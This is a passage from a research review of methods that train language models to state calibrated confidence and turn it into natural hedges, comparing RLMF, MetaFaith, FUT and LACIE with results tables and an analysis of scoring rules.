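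The policy writes a confidence number after each sentence. For each response, the researchers compute the share $F$ of sentences whose number is close to the confidence estimated from other samples. They also ask the policy to predict that share. The accuracy of its prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F)^2$$

If three of four sentences match, $F$ is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 then gives a $Z$ of 1, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 0.75. GRPO compares each response with its group's average. When the part of that difference due to faithfulness is positive, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) multiplies that part by $1 + Z$, so the policy learns most from faithful responses with good predictions.

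A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the response to include hedges. It receives a list of hedges suited to each sentence's number, along with details such as the intended audience. The developer can change the hedging style without retraining the policy.

Liu and colleagues trained each policy on 2,000 trivia questions and tested it on ten datasets, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. They compared RLMF with two earlier methods for prose, MetaFaith and Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). MetaFaith uses prompting, while FUT fine-tunes a model on answers with hedges in fixed sentence templates.

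| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards without $Z$, numbers | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

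A second model can turn sentence-level confidence numbers into hedges with about the same meaning. Human raters preferred these hedges to those of FUT at least 95% of the time on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context.

The benefit of $Z$ was large for Qwen and modest for Llama. For Llama, the version without $Z$ had the better Brier score (0.20 against 0.26). The score here compares the consistency of the model's samples with whether its answers were right, so a reader who wants hedges to mark likely errors might prefer the version without $Z$.

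In this pipeline, the policy has learned to write numbers, and the second model adds hedges even if the user doesn't ask for them. The faithfulness score doesn't penalize repetition, so a long answer could hedge sentence after sentence and still score well. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason for leaving the wording to a separate step.

LACIE, an earlier method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues include in their comparison, trains a model's wording directly. One model answers, and a second acts as a listener, judging from the phrasing how confident the answer sounds. DPO training then favors answers whose apparent confidence matches whether they are correct. Tan and colleagues report that LACIE led models to abstain more when unsure. The method needs known correct answers to build its preference pairs, and what the model learns depends on how well the simulated listener matches real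 readers.

### From stated numbers to ordinary wording

Some evidence suggests that a model's numerical confidence and its hedging are linked. In the earlier experiment by Leng and colleagues, PPO on prompts that never asked for confidence still changed the numbers that the model stated later. The effect may also run the other way, so that training a model to give accurate numbers makes its hedging more accurate. But the tests of PPO-M, PPO-C, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt all asked for a number. A model could learn to write an accurate "Confidence: 60%" as a separate skill and still give the same answer without any hedge to a user who didn't ask for one.

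A developer could apply a proper score to an answer's wording by assigning a probability to each phrase. If a grader reads a hedged answer as 50% confidence and a plain one as 99%, the squared score favors whichever phrase has the number closer to the true probability. Hedging therefore scores better on average when the answer is less than 74.5% likely to be right. The logarithmic score raises that threshold to about 85% because it penalizes wrong plain answers so heavily. A policy trained on the logarithmic score would hedge answers that are right four times out of five, which many users would find excessive.

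A phrase for the middle of the scale, such as "probably" at 80%, would reduce the needless hedging. But Liu and Cohan found that models often use different hedges at similar levels of confidence, so the model would also have to learn from the grader's numbers which hedge matches which level of confidence.

Damani and colleagues have released their trained models, so researchers could ask ordinary questions of both the RLCR model and the one trained on correctness alone. They would not ask for confidence, and would count the hedges on right and wrong answers separately. If the calibration of the RLCR model's numerical confidence extends to its wording, it should hedge more of its wrong answers than the other model does, without hedging many more of its right ones.
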